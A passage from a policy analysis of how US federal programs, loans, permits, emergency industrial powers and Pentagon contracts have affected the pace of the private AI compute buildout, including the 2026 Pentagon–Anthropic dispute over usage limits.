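Argonne has not yet secured all the money for a machine of that size. In July 2026 it asked companies how they might help build a national center with 100,000 AI chips, again with Nvidia as the main partner. This may be Solstice under another name. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private finance over 18 months. That is five times the $1.2 billion Congress declined to provide. The center would add computing power only if its investors would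 not otherwise have bought the same chips.

### The National AI Research Resource

Academics and students have a separate public program, the National AI Research Resource, to give them free access to computers, datasets and models from agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partners started it as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had recommended funding it with $2.6 billion over six years. Even at that level, a year's budget would pay for only about two weeks of the computing contract between Google and SpaceX described earlier.

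The program can help academics test ideas that companies neglect, but it cannot train a frontier model. Its future depends partly on the NSF's budget, which the administration asked Congress to cut from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026).

### How Genesis could still affect AGI

Suppose the mission fully achieves its goal, and AI research, like other research, becomes twice as productive by late 2035. If algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, they would be twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, that would bring progress forward by about three months, and only by late 2035. Many scientists would surely have adopted the same AI tools without Genesis, so the true gain would be smaller.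 To have a larger effect, Genesis would have to relieve some particular shortage.

The government's clearest advantage is in scientific data. The order calls the federal collection the world's largest, and a developer cannot easily reproduce decades of measurements from reactors or particle accelerators. Data with known answers could also help train models to reason about science. Teams have brought hundreds of datasets up to standard, but Gil says preparing the data still takes "a huge amount of effort". One of the October projects plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

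So far the mission has produced better-organized data but has not clearly improved frontier models. Much of the data may never reach the companies that train those models, because the order requires the department to vet outside users and protect classified and proprietary material. Gil has said some of the mission's own models will be open and others classified.

Chip design could affect AI more directly. The physics laboratory Fermilab leads a project called AXESS, which aims to shorten the design of custom chips from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Its chips are for intense radiation and extreme cold, conditions that data centers do not face. The method might transfer, but AI chip companies already use AI in their design work. Faster design would not relieve the shortages of wafers, packaging and memory, although a design that got more arithmetic from each wafer would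 help. The department announced the AXESS award only in October, so there are no results yet.

Argonne's AI4HPC project could have a similar effect through software. It uses AI to write, speed up and check programs for supercomputers, and faster code gets more work from the same chips. But frontier developers have strong reasons to speed up their own code, and far more engineers to do it.

The Genesis Mission's energy projects are unlikely to power a large AI data center before 2029, given how long nuclear, fusion and geothermal plants take to build. Prometheus, a group of 32 partners under Idaho National Laboratory, is applying AI to the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants. Another project is building a simulation of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device, and a third is mapping underground heat. Any of them might lower the cost of electricity in the 2030s.

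GridFM 2.0, a project under Brookhaven National Laboratory, could help sooner. It aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. Grid operators have to study how a large new plant or data center would affect the network before they connect it. Faster studies could shorten the wait for a connection, but not the wait for transformers and turbines. The department has not yet reported that any data center was connected earlier because of the project.

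The mission also trains researchers. In October the department announced $96 million for early-career scientists and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will typically finish around 2032, too late to help if AGI arrives in the next few years. The proposed NSF cut of $4.8 billion a year is 50 times the size of the early-career awards. The foundation funded research behind modern AI for decades, Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu. If Congress accepted even a small part of the cut, the country could end up training fewer AI researchers.

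Government demand for frontier models could in principle finance their developers, but for now much of the support goes from the companies to the government. OpenAI is contributing $200 million in resources to the mission, and Nvidia is contributing $1 billion, less than one day of its recent data-center sales. The companies may gain customers, since scientists who learn to work with free models may later pay for them. But if agencies eventually bought $2.5 billion of AI services a year, that would equal only about 0.3 percent of what the four largest companies are spending on capital projects in 2026. Developers might benefit more from seeing where their models fail on hard scientific problems, though they can also learn this from the researchers who already pay for access.

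## How much has Washington sped up the private buildout?

By December 2026, federal help had probably sped up the private AI buildout by a few weeks at most. Washington's largest contribution is to a campus in Ohio that will not run any chips until 2028. Faster permits could make a bigger difference in later years, if the states let companies build.

### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center venture, at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. None of the money was federal, but Trump promised to support the companies with "unprecedented speed and urgency", according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

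The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction. Its developer, Crusoe, had applied five months earlier to build a 360-megawatt (MW) gas plant there, and Texas approved the permit in six days. Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024. Federal support for such projects also predates the Trump administration, since President Biden's order of January 14, 2025 made it US policy to enable the building of AI data centers.

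Vedomosti's *OpenAI опередила график по наращиванию вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* (2026) notes that Stargate has since become a brand name for all of OpenAI's data centers. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had secured 10 GW of American computing capacity, a goal it had set for 2029. Most of that capacity was under contract rather than in operation. OpenAI had signed for 3 GW of the total in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

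Four of the sites show how little of the work has been federal.

| Site | Planned size | Progress | Federal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Two buildings in March 2026, six more due during the year | White House announcement |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.6 GW of gas power | Construction well under way | None known |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | Buildings going up, state air permit pending | Review of a gas pipeline |
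| Pike County, Ohio | 8 GW for computing | First 0.8 GW due in 2028, the rest by 2032 | Land and a gas plant |

OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene data center to about 2 GW, partly because of power delays, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. The New Mexico campus matters more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, almost three times the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

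About 20 banks lent $18 billion for the New Mexico campus. Oracle later sent the developer a force majeure notice, which claims that events outside a company's control excuse it from its obligations. The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount* reports that HSBC then sold about $300 million of the debt for roughly 85 cents on the dollar. The campus's power supply still needs a state air permit. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* reports that the company building the power supply gave up its right to a decision by November 23 rather than risk a refusal.

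OpenAI would probably have built most of Stargate without the White House. Its contracts reached 10 GW four months before it leased the Ohio campus. Presidential backing also hasn't given OpenAI an obvious advantage, since Cleanview finds that OpenAI's sites take longer and cost more than its competitors'.

### Federal land and Japanese money in Ohio

The Ohio campus is the strongest case for federal help. It will stand partly on private land and partly on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant that the Department of Energy controls, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026). The plant was one of 16 federal sites the department offered for data centers in 2025. The department announced the project in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In August, OpenAI (2026)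 agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity there for 20 years from SB Energy, SoftBank's energy company.

The campus is also due to receive money from a foreign investment pledge. In a 2025 trade deal, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. According to the trade site Baxtel, about $33.3 billion of Japanese funding is to pay for 9.2 GW of gas plants on the campus, and the US government would own the plants. Washington would not need to ask Congress for the money.

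That works out at $3.6 billion a gigawatt, more than three times the rate Berg and Ho assumed in 2025. The shortage of turbines may explain some of the difference. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for the most efficient kind. The three main manufacturers of these turbines said they did not plan to expand production much.

How much capacity the Ohio site adds depends on where OpenAI would have gone instead. A large site with federal support is hard to replace, but OpenAI had found 10 GW elsewhere. Nvidia would also have sold the chips meant for Ohio to other buyers.

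### Loans, purchase contracts and tax breaks

The Department of Energy can lend money to power companies or guarantee their loans, which lowers the interest they pay. In October 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion in loans to the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines. In November it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

If the federal loan's interest rate is 1.5 percentage points lower than Constellation would have paid elsewhere, the loan saves the company $15 million a year. The reactor would bring in about $660 million a year if it ran 90 percent of the time and sold its electricity at $100 a megawatt-hour. In September 2024, over a year before the loan, Microsoft had agreed to buy that electricity for 20 years, so the restart was going ahead anyway and the loan mainly made it cheaper.

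An offtake agreement, a promise to buy a plant's future output, helps a builder that has no customers yet. The Department of Energy does something similar for power lines by buying rights to part of a planned line's capacity, which assures lenders of some income. It resells the rights when other customers appear. In October 2024 it selected Southern Spirit, a 320-mile line between Texas and the Southeast, for a contract of up to $360 million. A line that long takes years to build, so it could not have supplied any data center by 2026.

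Tax breaks reach far more companies. The tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of chips and other equipment in the year they start using it. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, a dollar of deductions is worth about 85 cents if future savings are discounted at 10 percent a year. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, deducting the whole dollar at once saves about 3 cents per dollar of equipment.

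If 60 percent of Alphabet's roughly $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 buys equipment for American sites, full deduction is worth almost $4 billion to the company. If every company spent its saving on more chips, prices did not rise, and compute grew fivefold a year, compute would arrive about a week earlier. With an elasticity of supply of 0.5, it would arrive two days earlier. The same law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. That adds $2 billion for a factory with $20 billion of eligible costs, but the factory would take years to open.

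### Equity stakes

In August 2025 the government agreed to take almost 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already awarded Intel that money, including $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants, so the deal did not increase the total award. Intel owns EMIB-T, the chip-packaging method that TSMC's chief executive welcomed as a way around his own company's packaging shortage. If the stake helps Intel expand packaging, it could raise AI chip output more than a stake in an AI developer would.

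The administration has also been discussing a stake in OpenAI for over a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Under one proposal, OpenAI would give shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that pays American citizens. This would bring OpenAI no cash for chips, but it could make borrowing cheaper if lenders concluded that Washington would never let a company it partly owned fail.

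### The argument over a backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government "backstop" the company's borrowing by promising to cover lenders' losses, but she quickly withdrew the idea. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other developers would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the government should not guarantee OpenAI's data centers.

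But OpenAI had asked for related help in an 11-page letter to the White House science office, which sought "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for the AI industrial base, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026). Altman distinguished between guarantees for chip factories, which he supported, and guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers. The two would expose taxpayers to different borrowers, though OpenAI would benefit from both.

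A year later, lenders were much more worried. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about $50 billion of debt, and the price of insuring it against default had risen to about 13 percent a year, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. At that price, insuring all of the debt would cost $6.6 billion a year. A free federal guarantee would be worth roughly that much to CoreWeave and its lenders, though less for loans already secured by chips or customer contracts.

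A bailout now has opponents on both the left and the right. Horowitz, a conservative, wants investors to absorb the losses. The Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that the government has begun a covert bailout by loosening rules. They cite, for example, securities regulators' decision in August to exempt some data-center bonds from requirements that normally apply when lenders package and resell debt. The exemption may lower borrowing costs, but unlike a guarantee, it leaves the losses with investors.

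Nvidia already provides a backstop larger than any of these federal loans. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio campus and could owe SB Energy up to $105 billion. The money would cover a loss in the site's value if OpenAI failed to pay or became insolvent, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. But a slump in AI would hurt Nvidia's sales just as the claims arrived, so a federal guarantee would be more dependable then.

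Rescuing old debt would add little compute, because a bankrupt company's chips can keep running under a new owner. Guaranteeing new loans could add more. The highest estimate for the Ohio campus, $500 billion, implies at least $50 billion a gigawatt. At $50 billion a gigawatt, five 1 GW sites would cost $250 billion, and a $100 billion guarantee could cover 40 percent of that. The guarantee would add only one site if lenders would have financed the other four anyway.

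### Permits

On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million. He also told them to exempt more of these projects from lengthy environmental reviews and to make federal land available. But the order binds only federal agencies, and states issue many of the permits that matter most. In November 2026, after a two-month pause in such approvals, Texas approved 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW for OpenAI's Shackelford campus (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*).

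Congress has now gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the House passed 249 to 176 on December 1 and Trump has said he will sign. The bill shortens permit timelines, narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to revoke permits, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). It covers power lines and pipelines as well as power plants, so it could relieve more than one cause of delay.

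The bill also makes large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Their transmission costs could reach $55 billion over a decade, about $35 billion more than under current policy, according to an estimate that *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) attributes to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors. The four largest companies would gladly pay the full sum to get electricity sooner, since it averages $5.5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of their capital spending.

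State politics could cancel out the federal speedup. In nine states, the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on new data centers. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41 percent of the national total, according to a Cleanview count cited in Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026). One of them is Texas, which approved Crusoe's plant in six days, leaving little for Washington to speed up.

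### What six months at one site is worth

Suppose a faster permit lets a 1 GW site open on January 1, 2027, instead of July 1. At two-thirds of a kilowatt each, it holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had 27 million in mid-2026 and the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, it has about 49 million on January 1. The time gained is

T = ln(1 + 1.5/49) / ln 3.3 = 0.025 years

or nine days. By the end of June the national stock is 89 million, and the site's contribution is worth only five days. On July 1 the site would have opened anyway, and the gain disappears. The permit saves six months at one site, while the rest of the country's data centers open when they would have opened without it.

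Even the nine-day figure depends on the site's chips otherwise sitting in storage for lack of power. If other data centers have room for them, opening the site early only changes where the chips run.

A reform that speeds up many sites helps more. If a fifth of all capacity always opened six months early, the national total at any time would be 0.8 + 0.2 × √3.3 = 1.16 times as large. That would put the total six to seven weeks ahead, provided chip production keeps up. A six-month delay to 41 percent of capacity would set the total back by about two months, though builders would avoid some of that delay by moving to other states.

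### The strongest lever, or credit for private plans?

The case for facilitation rests on its low cost. A broad permitting reform might gain six or seven weeks for very little public money, while an Apollo-sized budget would gain about nine weeks if chip prices stayed the same and three weeks with an elasticity of 0.5. Companies can raise their own capital, but only the government can waive a federal review or lease out federal land. Blum calls power the biggest roadblock to AI infrastructure, and in Northern Virginia the wait for a grid connection has grown from two years to as much as seven.

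The timing of several projects is evidence against a federal speedup. Texas had approved Abilene's power plant before Trump took office, Microsoft had contracted for Constellation's reactor before the federal loan, and Washington had awarded Intel its money before asking for shares. When the grid was too slow, developers bought their own gas engines and turbines. Trump's policies could even slow the buildout. In November he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Such a tax would make it harder for companies to avoid domestic opposition by building elsewhere.

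The skeptics have the better evidence about the chips running in 2026. Facilitation could still speed up the buildout more than anything else Washington has tried, because it could shorten delays at many sites at once, but one project cannot show much of that effect. Suppose nobody would have built the Ohio campus without federal help, and its first 800 MW open in mid-2028 with chips as efficient as those planned for New Mexico. If the national stock has only doubled each year since mid-2026, the campus would put the country about eight days ahead.

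## What can emergency industrial powers do?

The US government has so far helped AI companies with land, loans and permits, which they are free to turn down. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president give companies orders. An order could get one AI project its transformers or chips months or even years sooner, but mostly by making other buyers wait. The act also authorizes funding for new factories, but these take years to open, and Congress has given the program far less than a private AI company spends.

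### The three parts still in force

Congress passed the DPA for the Korean War and has since let four of its seven parts, called titles, lapse. Adam Levin of the Congressional Research Service described the other three to a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025).

| Part | What the president can do | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put defense orders ahead of others; allocate materials, services and facilities | Move a project to the front of a supplier's queue |
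| Title III | Buy, promise to buy, lend, guarantee loans, subsidize production | Pay for new factories |
| Title VII | Demand information from companies; approve voluntary agreements among them | Let rival developers cooperate with some protection from antitrust law |

The Defense Production Act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't mention AI, but a military AI model would qualify, and a power plant for a data center probably would too. Before agencies can use Title I for a program, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must find in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense.

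### Could the government requisition power plants?

Berg and Ho assume that the Defense Production Act would let the government requisition power plants for a national project. That power was in Title II, which lapsed in 1953. A president who seized a plant anyway would face a 1952 Supreme Court decision that Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority.

Title I might still get the project some of the electricity. It lets the government allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and Congress has designated energy as a strategic and critical material. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used the act during California's energy crisis to keep electricity and gas flowing to the state's utilities, according to WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). By analogy, the government could try to make power plants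 near Abilene sell to the AI project first, while their owners kept the plants and the revenue.

However, the California orders kept existing customers supplied, whereas an order for AI would take electricity away from them. A 14 GW cluster would draw power equal to about a sixth of Texas's 2023 record demand. The president must also find that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without "appreciable hardship" in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Taking a sixth of a state's electricity would cause such hardship. Berg and Ho's idea is therefore plausible for a few plants but not for the whole cluster.

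### A priority order, from government to factory

Suppose the government wants 20 large transformers for an AI campus. If the energy secretary finds in writing that the campus's power supply is necessary for national defense, the Commerce Department's priority system allows the order to carry a rating and a required delivery date. The campus's builder can place the order itself, because ratings can apply to contracts between private companies. A "DO" rating puts the order ahead of ordinary orders, and a "DX" rating, the kind Apollo had, puts it ahead of DO orders too. The transformer factory passes the rating on to its steel and copper suppliers, which must give its orders the same priority.

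If the factory makes ten transformers a month and already has 240 on order, the campus would normally receive its 20 in the 25th and 26th months. With the rating, it gets them in the first two months, so each arrives 24 months early and each of the other 240 arrives two months late. The factory's total output does not change, so the campus's gain of 480 transformer-months (20 × 24) equals the other buyers' loss (240 × 2).

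The AI industry as a whole gains only to the extent that the delayed buyers wanted their transformers for something other than AI. If half of the 240 transformers were meant for other data centers, the industry would lose half of what the campus gained. It would keep the whole gain if all of them were meant for housing and hospitals.

The government can issue rated orders quickly. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, for work that included housing and restoring electrical systems. Suppliers and their other customers may be less patient with such orders when they benefit an AI company.

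Moving to the front of the queue would help even more with gas turbines, since the wait for the most efficient kind is as long as seven years. But American priority orders do not bind the German and Japanese factories of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, two of the three main manufacturers.

If electricity were scarcer than chips, and priority orders raised the AI capacity added in a year by 10 percent, national AI capacity would grow 3.53-fold that year instead of 3.3-fold, which would put it about three weeks ahead. As long as chips are scarcer, the same orders add no capacity for the industry as a whole.

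### Priority for chips

The government could place a rated order with Nvidia, an American company, and receive its chips before Microsoft or Meta. It could not order TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make more processors, or South Korean factories to make more memory. The law covers TSMC's Arizona plants and Micron's American ones, but their production lines are already busy. A rated order would mostly change who gets Nvidia's existing supply.

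This would still be valuable to a state project that wanted one very large cluster. The rules forbid suppliers from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, so the project would largely avoid the price increases that a large new buyer would otherwise cause. But rising prices encourage suppliers to expand. A project that bought its chips at the old price would weaken that incentive and contribute less to future supply than one that had to bid for them.

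### Money for new capacity

Title III can increase total supply. Before using it to buy goods or subsidize production, the president must personally determine that an item is essential to national defense, that industry will not provide it in time without help, and that the aid is the most practical remedy. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall normally requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair defense.

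On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued a series of energy determinations covering grid equipment, natural gas, and other areas. Each invoked the waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, and President Biden had used it for other supply chains in 2023. A waiver removes the spending limit but provides no money. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic.

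A law that Trump signed in 2025 included $1 billion for energy projects critical to national security, according to *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (The Straits Times). That would pay for less than 0.3 GW of capacity at the price of the planned gas plants in Ohio. The Energy Department was drawing on Defense Production Act (DPA) money for the grid because a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out, according to *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, October 20, 2026). DPA funds were therefore partly replacing other federal money.

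Two days later Trump made a similar determination for oil production and refining. Vice President J.D. Vance had already said the administration would use the act to help expand a refinery in Texas. Fuel prices are high because of the war with Iran, so transformers may have to compete with refineries for money from the same fund.

Spending the money on new factories would achieve more. Suppose the government pays for a second transformer factory as large as the one in the example, and construction takes three years. If ten new orders arrive each month, the wait stays at two years until the new factory opens. The two factories then need another two years to clear the backlog. A contract signed in early 2027 would begin to shorten the backlog in 2030 and eliminate it in 2032.

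Title III is less suited to the chip shortage. It can help only companies that do substantially all of the research, engineering and production for a contract in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia. TSMC would struggle to meet that requirement for its newest processes, because it develops them in Taiwan. Intel's packaging business is a better candidate, but guaranteeing it a few billion dollars of orders would take several times the $1 billion Congress set aside for energy.

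The Pentagon has asked for much more, about $30.4 billion of DPA funding for fiscal 2027. The main items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even if some of the rest were for chips, the stopgap law for now bars the Pentagon from starting projects that had no funding in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

Executive Order 14421 of August 2026 may restrict foreign grid equipment, which could worsen the equipment shortage. If imports supplied 80 of every 100 large transformers and the restrictions kept out a quarter of them, American factories would have to double their output to compensate. The government could use priority orders to decide who got the remaining 80, but the orders could not replace the missing 20. The restrictions might be justified on security grounds, but they could still delay data centers.

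### Agreements between rivals

Title VII lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies. A company acting under one has a legal defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims. In June 2026 Trump authorized the Pentagon to use this power for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge, wanted companies to "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). He had been working toward such an agreement since about September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, so even willing participants may need most of a year to begin.

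Under a Title VII agreement, AI developers could share the results of failed experiments or contribute chips to a joint training run, which would bring some of the benefits of pooling without a merger. But any lab could refuse, and the leading lab would have the most to lose by sharing its methods. Title VII might also protect an agreement to postpone a dangerous training run, so it could slow AI development as well as speed it up.

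### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. Anthropic had a $200 million defense contract but would not let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. A senior defense official told the *Washington Post* that Hegseth would otherwise invoke the act, "compelling them to be used by the Pentagon" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*). The Pentagon also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cost it other business. The two threats were hard to reconcile,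 because together they implied that the military needed Claude but could not use it safely.

The most obvious legal basis was Title I, which requires companies to accept and perform priority contracts. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the act to force a company to make something it considered unsafe, or to set the conditions on which it serves customers. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, also called the move unprecedented and said it could lead to a wave of lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*.

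The Commerce Department's rules would have given Anthropic an argument for refusing a rated order. They generally let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have said that its usage limits were regular terms and that a Claude without safeguards was a different product. The government could have replied that the rule on terms of sale is about price and payment, and that it was ordering the same model Anthropic already sold. The government would have had a stronger case for access to the existing model than for a retrained version.

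Amodei refused the day before the deadline, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Mint's *Can Anthopic be blacklisted by Trump admin?*. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). He did not force the company to work for the military. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to bar Anthropic from military contracts, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That case was about excluding a supplier, so it did not settle whether the government can force one to work for it.

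### Could the act make a lab train a model or give up its chips?

The government would have its strongest case for ordering computing time. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out chips, so a rated contract would require them to provide a service they already sell. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the government could place orders with the chips' owners without ordering the labs to do anything. The act also protects companies from damages if obeying an order makes them break other contracts.

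A president could in principle assemble a large pool of chips this way without owning any, but the government would still have to pay for the computing time. It could also try to allocate data centers directly as "facilities". FEMA allocated scarce medical supplies during the pandemic, but redirecting millions of chips from paying customers would be a far larger use of that power, and companies would almost certainly sue.

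A court fight over an allocation order could last longer than the time the order would save. Pooling might bring AGI forward by four to six months, but the appeals court ruled on Anthropic's blacklisting seven months after the threat. If judges suspended an allocation order for that long, it would probably come too late to help.

Forcing a lab to train a new model would be harder. The nearest precedent dates from April 2020, when the government used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to make 30,000 ventilators. Ventilators were new to General Motors, but the company had already begun working with a ventilator maker and knew what it had to deliver. Nobody can specify a frontier model that precisely in advance, so a reluctant lab could deliver a mediocre one and claim it had done its best.

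Title I also excludes employment contracts. The government could give an order to a lab, but it could not use Title I to stop the lab's researchers from resigning. Compulsion is therefore much better suited to obtaining equipment than to directing research.

The act does not let the government confiscate the chips themselves. Title III offers a way to buy part of a company with its consent. The Pentagon used it in 2025, when it agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The act does not mention equity investments, and members of Congress have questioned the legal basis for this one.

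### Expiry and proposed limits

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed them for only months at a time. They lapsed in October 2025 and returned in November. Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2 extended them to December 11, according to its text on GovInfo. Government funding runs out the same day, and any year-end budget deal could include another extension.

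A lapse would not end every power, because the provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from damages are permanent. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, and after a lapse in 1990–91 it restored the powers retroactively. The short extensions do more harm to Title III, because a company deciding whether to build a factory wants a buyer for ten years, and an agency whose legal authority lasts ten weeks will find it harder to promise that convincingly.

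H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the act to September 2031 and limit Title I's priority powers to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might not restrain a determined president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves, as Trump did over energy on his first day back in office. But the president would have to justify an AI mobilization publicly as an emergency, instead of relying on a secretary's written finding.

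The bill would loosen some limits on Title III and tighten others. It would remove the need for an act of Congress to approve large projects, and raise the amount the DPA fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. But it would abolish the waiver that Trump used in April and keep government stakes acquired under the act below 15 percent. Subsidies could last only a year, with renewals of up to 180 days. A fab takes two to three years to build, so its owner could not count on a subsidy lasting until the fab produced its first chip.

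## Do defense and intelligence budgets pay for frontier AI?

The US government can also support frontier developers as an ordinary customer, without using emergency powers. So far its purchases have been small relative to their other revenue, and no publicly known contract pays for training a larger general model. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would fund far more AI chips, but Congress has not approved it.

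### A $200 million ceiling and a $2 million commitment

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop military uses for their models. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025).

A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement. The government owes nothing until it obligates money, or legally commits it. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 obligated to each of Anthropic, Google, and AIQ Phase LLC, evidently xAI's contracting entity. OpenAI's agreement, signed a month earlier, started with the same amount obligated.

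At the end of March 2026, the procurement database HigherGov still showed about $2.0 million obligated to OpenAI. An amendment had extended the work to June 2027 and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The database may omit classified or separate orders, so OpenAI may have received more. Google rents about 110,000 chips from SpaceX. At the rate Google pays, $2 million would rent all of those chips for an hour and a half, and the full $200 million would rent them for about a week.

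The agreements could still lead to larger sales. They use a type of contract, called an other transaction agreement, that lets the Pentagon award a production contract after a successful prototype without holding a new competition.

### Adapting models, not training them

The Pentagon's AI office called its approach "commercial-first", which means adapting what companies have already built. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for combat, logistics, intelligence and decision-making. The agreements also provide for sharing data in both directions, which could show developers where their models fail.

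An amendment to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon comes closest to paying for model development. It covers "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). One version defined these as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final contract omits it. Even under that version, the Pentagon would have been paying OpenAI to change when a model refuses requests, which takes far less computing than training a new model.

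In October 2025, US Cyber Command awarded OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. The purchasing code is for teaching people, so the contract almost certainly pays for staff lessons.

### Classified networks and intelligence agencies

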